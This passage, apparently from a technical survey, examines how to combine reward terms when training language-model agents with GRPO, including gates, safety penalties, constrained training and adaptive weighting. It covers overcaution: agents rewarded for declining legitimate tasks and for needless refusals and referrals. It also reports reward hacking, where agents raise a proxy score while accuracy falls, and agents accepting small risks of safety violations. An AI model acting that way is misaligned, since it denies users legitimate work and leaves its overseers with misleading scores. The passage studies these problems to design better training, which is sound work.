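Whether a gate suits a task depends largely on how often rollouts meet its condition. Let $p$ be the chance that one rollout meets it, and suppose that the rollouts in a group of $G$ are independent. Then

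$$P(\text{none pass}) = (1-p)^G \qquad\qquad P(\text{all pass}) = p^G$$

$$P(\text{two or more pass}) = 1 - (1-p)^G - Gp(1-p)^{G-1}$$

The last of these matters because a gated term needs at least two passing rollouts to compare. If only one passes and the rest score zero, GRPO gives it the same advantage whatever its bonus. For groups of eight:

| Chance of passing | None pass | Two or more pass | All pass |
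|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 0.3% | 0% |
| 5% | 66% | 6% | 0% |
| 20% | 17% | 50% | 0% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 96% | 0.4% |
| 80% | 0% | 100% | 17% |
| 95% | 0% | 100% | 66% |

At a 1% pass rate, a bonus given only for success rarely affects training. A bonus added regardless of success still does, because it gives some failed attempts higher rewards than others. This is useful when the bonus rewards a step towards the right answer, such as asking a question or making a valid call, and harmful when it rewards giving up early. At low pass rates, helpful steps should therefore be rewarded even when the attempt fails, while brevity should be rewarded only on success or only once the agent succeeds more often.

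The developer can also make the condition easier to meet. A score that gives partial credit opens a gate more often than one that requires an exactly correct answer, and Verma warns that this gate worked only because $F_1$ gave partial credit on a good share of rollouts. The developer can also train the model to imitate good examples first. After that stage, 45% of the *ToolRLA* agent's rollouts earned some correctness credit. If the chance of earning credit was similar across queries, fewer than 1% of its groups of eight rollouts would have earned none.

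When the success rate is between about 20% and 80%, a gate works as intended. Most groups then contain both successes and failures, so the accuracy reward separates the two and the gated term ranks the successes.

Gating a term on accuracy can still cause problems at very high pass rates. If every answer in a group is right, accuracy no longer varies and the gated term alone decides the ranking. Leng, Si and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, give an example using GDPO with groups of eight, in which a right answer that is slightly too long is penalized more than a wrong answer in another group. If all eight answers are right and one has a length score 0.01 below the others, that answer gets an advantage of −2.47 before batch normalization. In a group with four short right answers and four wrong ones, each wrong answer gets −1.87.

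Leng and colleagues trained models on mathematics, coding, instruction-following and writing together, with a gated length reward for each. For a 4-billion-parameter model, removing the gated terms raised the mathematics score by 7.9 points and lowered the writing score by 5.3. Halving their weight raised the mathematics score far less, as one would expect if the damage comes from groups where only the gated term varies.

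Their method, CONCUR, adjusts the gated scores so that they can never reverse the order set by accuracy, and it gives equal scores to answers with perfect accuracy. For the same model, this raised the mathematics score from 41.3 to 48.8 and the writing score from 62.3 to 68.6. But when accuracy is pass or fail, all right answers tie, so nothing encourages the model to prefer a short right answer to a long one, and the length scores of right answers in mathematics did fall during training. Li and colleagues use a milder remedy, dropping groups in which every response earns the maximum task reward and choosing the largest $\alpha$ that almost never gives a negative advantage to a top-scoring response of average length.

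A developer should count these cases group by group, because they may not be apparent from the average pass rate. If half the tasks are trivial and the other half impossible, the average is 50%, but no group contains both a success and a failure. The gated term then has no effect on the impossible tasks, and it alone determines which attempts score higher on the trivial ones.

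## Safety as a weighted penalty and as a limit

Most rewards handle safety by subtracting a penalty when the agent does something harmful. In the four-rollout example, the penalty was 0.5. Rollout D deleted a file but still scored 0.91, while rollout C, which was harmless but wrong, scored 0.47. Without the penalty D would have scored 1.41, so the penalty must exceed 0.94 for D to rank below C.

### The penalty as a price

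Some researchers argue that raising the weight is the wrong kind of fix:

1. In a weighted sum, a violation lowers the total by a fixed amount.
2. The other terms can raise the total by more than that.
3. An agent trained on the total therefore learns to commit a violation whenever it gains more than it costs.
4. A limit rules out the violation whatever the gain, so a weighted sum can't hold a limit.

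*GPAgentBench-2K* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this to agents that act as family doctors. Accurate work elsewhere can't make up for failing to refer a high-risk patient to a specialist, but an agent trained on a weighted sum can still earn a high total reward despite the penalty if the accuracy reward is large enough. *SafeDojo* (2026) makes the same objection to fixed penalties for robots.

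The second premise is the weak one because the other reward terms usually have a maximum. In the four-rollout example, accuracy, format and efficiency add up to at most 1.5, and to at least 0 for any rollout with ten calls or fewer. Among rollouts within that call limit, a safety penalty above 1.5 therefore gives every rollout with a violation a lower total reward than any rollout without one.

### ToolRLA's penalty of 10

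In ToolRLA, an agent for financial advisers, Liu made the safety penalty larger than the other rewards combined. Those rewards total at most 3, and breaking a financial rule, for example by guaranteeing a return, subtracts 10. An otherwise perfect answer that breaks a rule therefore scores −7, below the minimum of 0 for answers that break none. Liu used text patterns to catch obvious violations and a small classifier to look for subtler ones.

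The share of answers that broke a rule fell from 12% to 0.8%, but the penalty may not deserve much of the credit:

| System | Answers that broke a rule |
|---|---|
| Earlier system of separate models | 12.0% |
| Imitation of worked examples only | 10.5% |
| GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward | 6.5% |
| GRPO with all four terms, correctness parts added | 6.2% |
| Full ToolRLA, with a final preference stage | 0.8% |

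According to Liu, the 6.2% system had the penalty of 10 and the 6.5% system didn't. That difference is one or two answers on 500 test queries. The full system multiplied the parts of the correctness score and was then trained further on 2,038 pairs of answers that compliance officers had ranked. Liu gives no violation rate for the full reward before that further training. Liu also reports that removing the penalty raised the rate, but gives no figure.

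Violations that the checker misses probably explain much of this, since no penalty, however large, discourages them. After 1,000 training steps, the checker flagged fewer than 3% of rollouts, but some of the rest were still non-compliant. For example, it passed an answer to a question about whether a client had made any large withdrawals. The model gave the figure, then speculated that she was losing confidence in the market and recommended monitoring her emotional state.

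Liu also reports that a penalty of 5 was too small and that 20 brought no further gain. The failure of 5 is puzzling, since it already puts a perfect answer with a violation at −2, below every compliant one. GRPO's normalisation does help to explain why 20 was no better. Suppose seven compliant rollouts in a group of eight score 1, 1.5, 2, 2, 2.5, 3 and 3, and the eighth would have scored 2.5 but broke a rule:

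| Penalty | Advantage of the violation | Gap between best and worst compliant rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −2.28 | 1.12 |
| 10 | −2.43 | 0.57 |
| 20 | −2.46 | 0.29 |

In a group of eight answers, a single violating answer can't have an advantage below −2.47. Doubling the penalty from 10 to 20 barely changes how strongly training discourages the violation, but it halves the difference in advantage between good and bad compliant answers.

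### Penalties and risk

A large penalty ranks finished rollouts correctly, but an agent has to act before it knows how a rollout will turn out. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.5 to the reward and causes a violation 1% of the time. A penalty of 10 then costs only 0.1 on average, so the shortcut still pays. To deter it, the penalty must satisfy

$$\text{penalty} > \frac{g}{p\,q}$$

where $g$ is the gain, $p$ is the probability of a violation, and $q$ is the share of violations that the checker detects. Here the penalty has to exceed 50 if the checker detects everything and 100 if it detects half. As with strict priority earlier, no finite penalty is large enough for every level of risk. The price argument therefore survives in a narrower form. A large penalty can stop an agent from choosing a certain violation, but the agent can still buy a small enough risk of one.

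GRPO makes the problem worse. Suppose four rollouts in a group of eight take the shortcut and nothing else varies. In 96% of such groups no violation occurs, and each shortcut gets an advantage of 0.94. In the other groups, the normalisation limits how negative the violation's advantage can be, so a shortcut's average advantage over all groups is about 0.9 no matter how large the penalty is. GDPO normalises safety separately, so a large enough safety weight does work, but in this example it would have to be about 66 times the weight on the gain.

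### Refusing as an easy way to stay safe

Large penalties also encourage agents to do nothing. In the four-rollout example, an agent that declines the task in the correct format, without calling a tool, earns 0.5, slightly more than C. Suppose an honest attempt earns the same as A when it is right and the same as C when it is wrong. An agent that is right 60% of the time then averages 1.05. With a penalty of 10, declining earns more on average once an attempt has more than a 5.5% chance of causing a violation. With the penalty of 50 needed to deter the shortcut, that threshold falls to 1.1%, which gives the agent a reason to decline a lot of legitimate work.

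In the preference stage, Liu's first version refused needlessly on 8% of queries. Liu reduced this to 1.5% by adding about 300 pairs that favoured a helpful answer over an overcautious one and by keeping the model closer to its starting point.

Refusing in words doesn't guarantee safe actions. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) tested five models on the same requests with and without tools. With tools, each model made unsafe calls for 10% to 52% of the harmful requests it refused in chat. Strengthening the model's internal refusal signal nearly eliminated these calls, but only at strengths that also suppressed harmless tool use or degraded the output. Any test of a safety term therefore has to count needless refusals as well as harmful actions.

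One way to discourage needless refusal is to reward the right response to each kind of request. Sha, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Agent Safety Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, label each training prompt as benign, malicious or sensitive. The agent earns a reward for carrying out a benign request, refusing a malicious one, or asking for confirmation before a sensitive one. It earns nothing for refusing a benign request or obeying a malicious one. For malicious prompts, Sha and colleagues first checked only that the agent made no tagged tool call, but the agent still tried to use tools without the tag. They therefore added a classifier that checks whether the reply is a refusal.

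*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that search agents produced harmful answers up to twice as often as the underlying models did without search, and up to three times as often after training for accuracy alone. Its safety reward gives unsafe answers a negative score and safe ones 1 to 4 points for helpfulness, so a bare refusal earns less than a reply that offers a safe alternative. A second term rewards safe search queries and penalises unsafe ones. Only a limited number of queries count, and later ones can count for less, which limits how much reward the agent can gain by adding harmless searches. For a 7-billion-parameter model, harmful answers fell by over 90%, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed close to that of an agent trained only for accuracy. Accuracy and safety scores apply to different prompts, so a reward for a correct answer cannot offset a penalty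 for a harmful one in the same rollout.

### Learning When to Act or Refuse

Agarwal, Siyan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Act or Refuse*, report both harm and needless refusal in unusual detail. They trained four open models with GRPO and a plain sum:

$$R = r_{\text{alignment}} + r_{\text{format}} - p_{\text{length}}$$

Before each action, the agent can write a block of safety reasoning. It can also call a refusal tool, which ends the rollout. The trainer samples four rollouts per task, and a judge model, GPT-4o, compares every pair. A rollout earns 1 for each comparison it wins and 0.5 for each tie, so the alignment term runs from 0 to 3. The format term adds up to 2. The length penalty starts at 400 tokens in a turn and rises by 1 for every further 400 tokens.

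This reward has no separate penalty for harm. The judge's instructions set the balance between safety and helpfulness. Under them, the agent should refuse clearly harmful tasks at once, never refuse harmless ones, and prefer to help in ambiguous cases. The alignment score is also purely relative, so the scores of the four rollouts always add up to 6, even if all four did something harmful.

Agarwal and colleagues trained on about 2,000 tasks and tested on different benchmarks. AgentHarm pairs each harmful task with a harmless one of similar difficulty. Agent Security Bench includes both tasks with hostile instructions and ordinary tasks without an attack. For the figures below, the hostile instructions were in the user's prompt. Each cell shows the result before and after training.

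| Model | Harm score | Harmful tasks refused | Harmless tasks refused | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.18 → 0.09 | 74% → 87% | 13% → 15% | 55% → 42% | 90% → 84% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.09 → 0.08 | 86% → 89% | 13% → 23% | 46% → 29% | 44% → 85% |
| Phi-4 | 0.06 → 0.09 | 94% → 88% | 43% → 19% | 19% → 28% | 78% → 91% |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.02 → 0.03 | 98% → 98% | 34% → 39% | 31% → 26% | 84% → 79% |

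The same reward made Qwen2.5-7B safer and Phi-4 more willing to help. Before training, Phi-4 refused 43% of harmless tasks. Training cut that rate by more than half but also made the model easier to attack. A strict limit on harm would not have allowed this trade-off.

Results also varied widely across six more runs of Qwen2.5-7B with identical settings, with harm scores from 0.03 to 0.15. The least harmful run refused 31% of harmless tasks, while a run with a harm score of 0.14 refused only 8%. The same reward can evidently lead to different balances between avoiding harm and accepting harmless tasks, and the smaller changes in the table could be due to chance.

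One training example shows how needless refusal gets rewarded. A user asked for a summary of research on sound therapy, a harmless request. The best rollout found and read a research file and received 2.5 for alignment. A rollout that refused came second with 2.0, ahead of two that answered from general knowledge, even though the judge had instructions not to favour this kind of refusal.

The safety reasoning itself seems to matter. Without a separate safety-reasoning block, Qwen2.5-7B refused 59% of harmful tasks after training, compared with 75% to 94% in the six repeat runs. Training also improved this model's ordinary tool use, raising its score on the basic multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard from 21.0% to 28.5%.

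A separate privacy test shows why harm rates should be reported with a measure of helpfulness. Phi-4's rate of leaking private information fell from 38% to 32% overall, but only from 42% to 41% among helpful responses, so most of the improvement came with less helpful responses.

### Three earlier designs for chat models

Before tool-using agents became common, developers of chat models tried combining safety with other rewards through a weighted sum, a switch between rewards, and a limit on unsafe behavior. OpenAI's rule-based rewards (2024) used a weighted sum. A language model checked each reply against short statements about, for example, whether a refusal was judgmental, and OpenAI added the weighted results to the score from an ordinary reward model. OpenAI fitted the weights so that sample replies were ranked in the desired order. This gives the weights a better basis, but a high enough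 score from the reward model can still outweigh a safety penalty.

Meta trained Llama 2 (2023) with separate reward models for safety and helpfulness, and switched between them. Only the safety score counted if the prompt was marked as risky or the reply's safety score was below 0.15. Otherwise, only the helpfulness score counted. This was a kind of gate, so extra helpfulness couldn't raise an unsafe reply's reward. But an unsafe reply could still rank above a safe one, because a reply with a safety score of 0.14 would get a higher reward than a safe reply with a helpfulness score of 0.05.

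Safe RLHF (2023), by Dai and colleagues, maximised helpfulness subject to a limit on the average harmfulness of the replies. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a small language model on the same kind of objective.

### Constrained training

Constrained training states the limit directly:

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d$$

$J_R$ is the average usefulness of the agent's rollouts, $J_C$ is their average harm, and $d$ is the bound. If harm is 1 for a rollout with a violation and 0 otherwise, $J_C$ is simply the violation rate. The usual method, Lagrangian relaxation, turns the two conditions into one expression with a multiplier $\lambda$:

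$$L = J_R - \lambda\,(J_C - d)$$

The trainer alternates between improving the agent on this expression and updating the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_C - d)\big)$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The multiplier rises while the agent breaks the bound and falls while harm is below it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, calls this often the most practical way to train an agent under constraints.

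Between updates, $\lambda$ is fixed, so $\lambda d$ is a constant that doesn't affect which behaviour is best. The agent therefore maximises $J_R - \lambda J_C$, a weighted sum with a safety weight of $\lambda$. The developer chooses an acceptable violation rate, and training adjusts $\lambda$ to produce it.

Suppose the shortcut adds 0.5 to the reward and causes a violation 1% of the time, and the bound is 0.2%. If the agent always takes the shortcut, it breaks the bound, so the multiplier rises. At 50, the shortcut's average penalty is 0.5, which equals its gain. The agent gets the most reward by always taking the shortcut when the multiplier is below 50 and by never taking it when the multiplier is above 50. The bound allows the shortcut in a fifth of rollouts, so the multiplier has to hover around 50 to keep the agent at that rate, and nobody has to work out that value in advance.

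Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, combined this method with GRPO. Their main test used a 3-billion-parameter model that plans routes for a car. The reward covered qualities such as progress and comfort, and the constraints required the car to avoid collisions it would be to blame for, stay in the drivable area and drive in the right direction, each in 99% of scenes. These are results on real scenes:

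| Training | Stayed in the drivable area | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 78.9% | 0.836 |
| Equal fixed weights | 66.1% | 0.954 |
| Fixed weights chosen from earlier weaknesses | 76.5% | 0.890 |
| Constrained, terms added before normalising | 88.7% | 0.868 |
| Constrained, terms normalised before adding | 92.8% | 0.796 |

Both fixed-weight runs normalised the terms before adding them. The constrained agents stayed in the drivable area far more often, and the better one gave up some progress to do so. It still left the area in 7.2% of scenes, although the bound allowed only 1%. Training an agent with a constraint therefore doesn't guarantee that it will meet the constraint, even on average.

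The order of operations mattered here too. When the trainer added the terms before normalising them, the multiplier for the drivable area rose almost to its maximum, but the agent still missed the target while its progress score kept increasing. Girgis and colleagues attribute this to the shared normalisation, which changes the effective weight of every term when one multiplier changes. The shortcut example suggests how this can happen, since the multiplier has no effect on the advantages in groups without a violation.

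Constrained training has helped less in a clinical setting. Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to question simulated patients, order tests, and either treat the patient or refer them to a specialist:

| Model | Correct diagnoses | Needed referrals missed | Needless referrals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.4% | 89.6% | 21.1% |
| GRPO | 48.5% | 83.6% | 28.5% |
| Constrained GRPO | 52.2% | 82.1% | 26.1% |

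The constrained agent missed 165 of the 201 needed referrals, compared with 168 for ordinary GRPO, a difference small enough to be chance. Chen and colleagues also capped the safety multiplier at 6 to keep training stable, and once the multiplier reaches that cap, it acts as a fixed penalty. Referring a patient is this task's version of refusing, and an agent can likewise look safer by doing it too often. Among the untrained models they tested, Kimi K2.6 missed only 40.3% of needed referrals, but it needlessly referred 71.8% of the patients it should have treated.

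*SafeWork-R1* shows that developers don't always use the stricter method for safety. Its developers trained safety with a fixed weighted sum and used the adaptive multiplier only in a later stage that taught the model to search. The constraint in that stage applied to the reliability of the model's confidence, not to harm.

### A bound on the average is not a guarantee

An agent can meet its safety limit and still cause harm every day. ToolRLA's agent handles more than 1,200 queries a day, so a 1% limit would permit about 12 violations daily. The training objective also does not reward the agent for staying further below the limit. In a simple grid-world test by Girgis and colleagues, violation rates rose towards the permitted 1% under the better version of constrained GRPO.

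The average also doesn't show how harm is distributed between rollouts, as with the agent that alternated between bold and cautious behaviour. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a bound on total cost doesn't guarantee safety at every step of a long task. The bound also applies only to the harm that the checker detects. If the checker misses half the violations, an agent that appears to just meet a 1% bound has a true violation rate of 2%.

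Setting the bound to zero doesn't solve this. A violation rate can't be negative, so the multiplier would never fall. Each detected violation would raise it further and strengthen the agent's incentive to refuse. The agent could still commit violations before the multiplier had risen far enough, or on tasks unlike those in training. If even one deleted file is unacceptable, the developer has to remove the agent's permission to delete files.

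## Fixed weights compared with weights that change during training

In constrained training, the multiplier changes the safety weight during a run to reach a violation rate set by the developer. Other methods have no such target and use statistics from recent rollouts to adjust the weights of all the reward terms.

### Saturated terms and a stable objective

The usual case against fixed weights is that agents learn some reward terms much sooner than others, so weights that suit the start of training may not suit the middle. He et al. argue that once an agent has nearly mastered a term, the remaining differences in its scores are mostly noise, which can hide progress on other terms. In one of their examples, only one of four rollouts makes any progress on a new term, scoring 0.03 above the group's average, but it happens to score 0.03 below average on a mastered term. Under GRPO with equal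 weights, these differences cancel and the rollout's advantage is zero. The highest advantage goes to a rollout that did slightly better on the mastered term by luck.

If the variation in a term's scores is noise, it should average out over many groups, so it slows learning more than it misdirects it. GRPO also reduces the problem on its own, because a term's actual influence falls as its scores get closer together. The argument against fixed weights is stronger for GDPO, because it rescales the scores of every term that varies to the same spread.

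Fixed weights keep the total reward comparable throughout training. Suppose an agent scores 0.5 on accuracy and 0.9 on format, which gives a total of 0.70 with equal weights. If a rule then raises the accuracy weight to 0.8, and accuracy improves to 0.55 while format stays at 0.9, the total falls to 0.62 even though the agent got better. If the rule had instead raised the format weight to 0.8, the total would have risen to 0.82 with no change in the agent. Two runs with changing weights may also end up with different weights, so their totals can't be used to tell which agent is better.

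### SAW

SAW (Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting), the method that He and colleagues propose, gives more weight to terms whose scores still vary a lot relative to their average. At each training step, the trainer shifts any term that can be zero or negative so that its scores are positive. It then computes each term's mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ over the whole batch, and sets the weights to

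$$w_k = \frac{c_k}{\sum_l c_l}, \qquad c_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k + \delta}$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Under GDPO, the trainer also multiplies the weights by the number of terms. The rule has no memory, so each batch gets new weights.

For a pass-or-fail term with pass rate $p$, $c$ is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Their product is $1-p$, so under GRPO, SAW makes a term's influence over the batch proportional to its failure rate. For example, if 95% of rollouts pass the accuracy check and 50% pass the format check, $c$ is 0.23 for accuracy and 1 for format, which gives accuracy a weight of 0.19 and format a weight of 0.81.

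He and colleagues compared SAW with equal weights on the ToolRL task and on summaries of Reddit posts, again averaging four evaluations of each model:

| Task and model | GRPO, equal weights | GRPO with SAW | GDPO, equal weights | GDPO with SAW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B | 32.55% | 33.53% | 33.82% | 34.02% |
| Tool calling, 3B | 36.27% | 36.35% | 35.58% | 36.62% |
| Summaries, 1.5B (out of 20) | 18.20 | 18.80 | 18.80 | 19.07 |

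SAW is ahead in all six comparisons, but the tool-calling gains range from 0.08 to 1.04 percentage points. The equal-weight baseline is also easy to beat, because ToolRL's correctness score has six times the range of its format score. The model learned the format sooner with SAW. A larger fixed format weight might have had the same effect, but He and colleagues didn't test one.

He and colleagues also tested the method from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, which computes a separate gradient for each reward term and favours terms whose gradients align with the overall direction. That paper reports better results than fixed weights in fewer training steps. In He and colleagues' tool-calling runs, the method scored higher than equal weights in three of four comparisons and lower in the fourth (35.60% against 36.27%). Each step took 2.6 to 2.9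 times as long, so needing fewer steps wouldn't necessarily save time. SAW added less than 3% to the time per step.

### DRBO

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *DRBO*, propose two rules with nearly opposite aims. The "inverse" rule gives more weight to terms that lag behind, and the "delta" rule gives more to terms that are still improving. Both first put the terms on a common scale by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, which the trainer estimates from a sample of scores. Every few steps, the trainer computes

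$$\text{inverse: } w_j = \frac{W_j/x_j}{\sum_i W_i/x_i}, \qquad x_j = \bar{r}_j + 1 + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}}$$

$$\text{delta: } w_j = \frac{\exp(W_j x_j/0.01)}{\sum_i \exp(W_i x_i/0.01)}, \qquad x_j = \Delta\bar{r}_j + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{n_j}}$$

Here $\bar{r}_j$ is the term's average score so far, $\Delta\bar{r}_j$ is the latest change in that average, and $W_j$ is a priority the developer sets in advance. At each step $t$, the trainer also draws one term at random according to the current weights, and $n_j$ is the number of times it has drawn term $j$.

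Without the square root, the inverse rule gives weights of 0.33 and 0.67 to two terms with averages of 1 and 0. The delta rule reacts far more sharply, giving a term about 148 times the weight of another if its average improves by 0.05 more.

The square root is meant to give more weight to terms that the trainer has rarely drawn. It does this in the delta rule, but the inverse rule, as published, divides by $x_j$ and so gives those terms less weight.

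Chen and colleagues tested the rules on two sets of questions that require answers with citations, ASQA and ELI5, and on a collection of online-shopping tasks. They trained with ReMax, a reinforcement-learning method that, like GRPO, needs no second network to supply a baseline. These are the average scores:

| Task | Model | Before training | Equal weights | Inverse | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
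| ASQA | Llama-2-7B | 44.46 | 46.11 | 47.11 | 47.56 |
| ASQA | Llama-3-8B | 43.62 | 48.71 | 49.15 | 47.68 |
| ELI5 | Llama-2-7B | 28.07 | 32.58 | 31.65 | 32.62 |
| ELI5 | Llama-3-8B | 35.32 | 36.46 | 36.92 | 36.84 |
| Shopping | Llama-3.2-1B | 36.92 | 34.67 | 36.31 | 34.00 |
| Shopping | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 37.19 | 38.93 | 39.52 | 38.20 |
| Shopping | Llama-3-8B | 48.27 | 45.88 | 51.58 | 48.29 |

The inverse rule beats equal weights in six of seven settings and the delta rule in four. The largest gain, 5.70 points, comes from a case where training with equal weights made the model worse. Chen and colleagues' significance tests, over four seeds, compare the inverse rule with the untrained model instead of with equal weights.

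The developer's choice of priorities mattered at least as much as the inverse rule. For the smallest Llama model, switching from equal weights to the inverse rule added 1.64 points on the shopping tasks. Doubling the preset priority of the reward for picking out names such as brands added another 2.96.

### SPARD

Zhi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *SPARD*, a paper from the language-processing conference ACL, also favour terms that are improving, but they discount improvements that come with erratic scores. For each term, the trainer keeps a moving average $\mu$ of the scores and a moving average $\sigma$ of their standard deviation. It then computes what the paper calls the reliable gain and updates the weights:

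$$Q_t^i = \Delta\mu_t^i - \beta\,\Delta\sigma_t^i$$

$$w_{t+1}^i = \frac{w_t^i \exp(\eta Q_t^i)}{\sum_j w_t^j \exp(\eta Q_t^j)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the change since the previous step. The constant $\beta$, set to 0.1, controls the discount for spread, and $\eta$, set to 3, controls how fast the weights change. The trainer updates the weights every four steps. If one of two equally weighted terms has a reliable gain of 0.05 and the other has none, the first term's weight rises from 0.50 to 0.54. After ten such updates, it reaches 0.82.

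Each update multiplies the old weight, so a term that improves and then levels off keeps the weight it has gained until other terms improve. This is odd, because the method is meant to shift emphasis away from terms that have stopped improving.

Zhi and colleagues trained chat models on 5,760 prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 to score eight reward terms. Their full method changes the reward weights during training and also changes how much each category of training data counts. The average across seven benchmarks rose from 48.46 with equal weights to 50.03 with the full method for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 62.17 to 63.69 for Qwen3-8B.

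Most of that gain doesn't come from changing the reward weights. Zhi and colleagues also tested each half of the method separately on five of the benchmarks, which average out as follows:

| Model | Equal weights | Reward weights change | Data weights change | Both change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.9 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.0 | 67.4 | 68.6 | 68.9 |

Changing only the reward weights adds about half a point. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the full method adds about 0.2 points on these benchmarks and does slightly worse than equal weights on coding and instruction following. None of the fixed-weight baselines had tuned weights.

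### GRAB and fairness between terms

A different approach is to look for weights that treat the terms fairly within each group. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Disagree*, do this with a method called GRAB (Group-Relative Advantage Balancing). For each group, the trainer drops terms that barely vary and calculates the matrix $C$ of correlations between the rest. It then chooses the weights $\alpha$ that minimise

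$$\alpha^\top C\,\alpha \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \alpha_m \ge 0, \quad \sum_m \alpha_m = 1$$

The rule is fair in the sense that, at the minimum, every term with a positive weight has the same correlation with the weighted sum of normalised scores, and every other term's correlation is at least as high. Suppose two terms have a correlation of 0.8 and a third is unrelated to both. The rule gives the related terms weights of 0.26 each and the third a weight of 0.47, so two terms that measure nearly the same thing don't count twice.

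GRAB then applies these weights to scores it has centred but not divided by their standard deviations, so terms with a wider spread still have more influence. When only two terms vary, their weights are always equal, whatever their correlation. GRAB can therefore differ from ordinary equal weighting only when at least three terms vary within a group, or when it drops terms that barely vary.

Unlike the other comparisons, this one includes a fixed baseline with tuned weights. Li and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model to answer questions about videos and find events in them. The reward had terms for format, task accuracy and length, and the best fixed setting they found gave task accuracy twice the weight of the other terms. The accuracy column averages nine scores from the paper, each a mean over three seeds. The last two columns give response lengths on two of the test sets.

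| Weights | Average accuracy | Tokens, Charades | Tokens, MLVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal, fixed | 51.2 | 846 | 5,327 |
| Tuned, fixed | 54.2 | 931 | 5,310 |
| One length weight, adjusted during training | 52.5 | 556 | 4,489 |
| GRAB | 54.4 | 579 | 4,536 |

Doubling one fixed weight gained 3.0 points, and GRAB gained only 0.2 more. The tuned weights and GRAB are within 0.8 points of each other on each of the nine scores. GRAB's clearer benefit is that its responses are 13% to 39% shorter across the four test sets. It also beat the single adjusted length weight on all nine scores at about the same length, which suggests that choosing weights group by group helped.

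### The case for tuning first

Without a tuned baseline, a gain over equal weights may only show that equal weights were a poor choice. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), a paper on writing reports of rare diseases, retrained a model from the same starting point with four sets of fixed weights on six reward terms, and the average scores ranged from 70.65 to 71.68. Removing one term lowered the average to 69.83. When results depend this little on the weights, a more elaborate way of choosing them can improve the results only slightly.

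Researchers had a similar debate about multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks and the simplest method adds up their losses. They proposed many ways to balance the tasks, including the minimum-norm method that GRAB adapts. In 2022, Kurin and colleagues reported that a plain sum with standard regularisation matched or beat the more complex methods, and Xin and colleagues found that such methods didn't improve on well-tuned fixed weights. These results may not hold for GRPO, which normalises rewards in a way that ordinary loss functions don't. They are still a good reason to compare any adaptive method with tuned fixed weights, although tuning requires another training run for every candidate setting.

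### Noisy and gamed terms

Adaptive rules can also increase a term's weight when they shouldn't. SAW can't distinguish useful variation in a term's scores from noise caused by an erratic judge. Under GRPO with fixed weights, doubling the spread of a term's scores doubles the term's influence relative to the others. SAW also doubles the weight, so the relative influence quadruples.

SPARD discounts noisy scores, but a reward-hacking agent can raise a term's score steadily with little noise. In Verma's search agent, the grounding score rose while accuracy on held-out questions fell. SPARD's rule would probably have given grounding more weight during that rise. DRBO's inverse rule can fail differently, by continuing to shift weight towards a term that the agent cannot improve.

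Fixed weights don't prevent reward hacking. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) found that changing the weights affected when a secondary term came to dominate training, but not the final outcome. It also analyzes tasks where a rollout can satisfy the main term or the secondary term, but not both. For a mixture of such tasks, zero can be the only fixed weight on the secondary term that is safe for all of them.

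### Who sets the trade-off

A developer who uses an adaptive rule no longer specifies how much each reward term counts relative to the others. This matters most for safety. Suppose an agent gets 60% of its answers right and 99% of its rollouts are safe. With SAW and GRPO, the penalty for an unsafe act is only about an eighth of the reward for a right answer. If 99.9% of rollouts are safe, it is about a twenty-sixth. The penalty for each violation shrinks as violations become rarer, which may be the opposite of what the developer wants.

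SAW and DRBO both let the developer multiply the adaptive weights by fixed priorities, but the results can be hard to predict. In one test, Chen and colleagues set priorities of 1 for fluency, 2 for correctness and 3 for citations. Under the delta rule, citation quality rose by 1.2 points compared with equal priorities, while fluency, the lowest priority, rose by 9.0.

A more cautious design changes only some of the weights. *What to Edit Next* (2026) trains a model to suggest six edits to an image. It adapts the weights for length and diversity but keeps the other three fixed, including the one for users' preferences. It also caps the diversity weight, because too much pressure for variety could make the model invent unrelated objects. An agent developer could similarly let the format and efficiency weights change within stated limits while keeping the accuracy and safety weights fixed.

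## Recording each reward term during training

Whether the weights are fixed or adaptive, the trainer combines the reward terms for each rollout into one total. The average total is easy to monitor, but it can stay level or even rise while the agent gets worse at its task. Recording each reward term separately requires storing only a few numbers per rollout and doesn't change the training.

### Three agents with the same total

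These three invented agents have the same average total under the weights from the four-rollout example (1.0 for accuracy, 0.2 for format, 0.3 for efficiency and 0.5 for safety):

| Agent | Accuracy | Format | Efficiency | Unsafe rollouts | Average total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 4% | 0.86 |
| Y | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 16% | 0.86 |
| Z | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 6% | 0.86 |

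If training turned X into Y, the total reward would not change, even though the agent would give a sixth fewer correct answers and take four times as many unsafe actions. Better formatting and two fewer tool calls per task would offset those losses.

### A term's contribution to the advantage

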